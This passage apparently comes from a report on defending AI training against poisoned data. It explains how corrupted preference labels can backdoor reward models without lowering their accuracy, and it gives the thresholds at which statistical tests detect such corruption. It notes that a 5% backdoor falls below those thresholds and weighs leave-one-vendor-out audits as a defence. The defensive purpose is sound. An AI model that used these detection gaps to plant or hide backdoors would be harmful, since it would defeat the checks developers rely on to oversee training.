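Developers can also look for sabotage after training, but the usual measure, how many comparisons a reward model gets right, may not reveal it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that corrupted preference labels could leave this accuracy normal while changing the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Statistical tests detected corruption of 10% or more when run on several trained models, and of 20% or more when run on a single model. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor with 5% corruption, so an attacker might succeed below the levels these tests detected.

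Some poisoned data has survived filtering. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) advise developers to also check data provenance and audit the trained model.

One such audit would compare a model trained on all the data with versions that each leave out one vendor's contribution. If an unwanted behaviour disappeared in only one version, the developer would know whose data to examine. This could be expensive for a large model, and it would miss a backdoor unless the developer happened to test the cue that triggers it. But it would work the same way whatever country the vendor was in.
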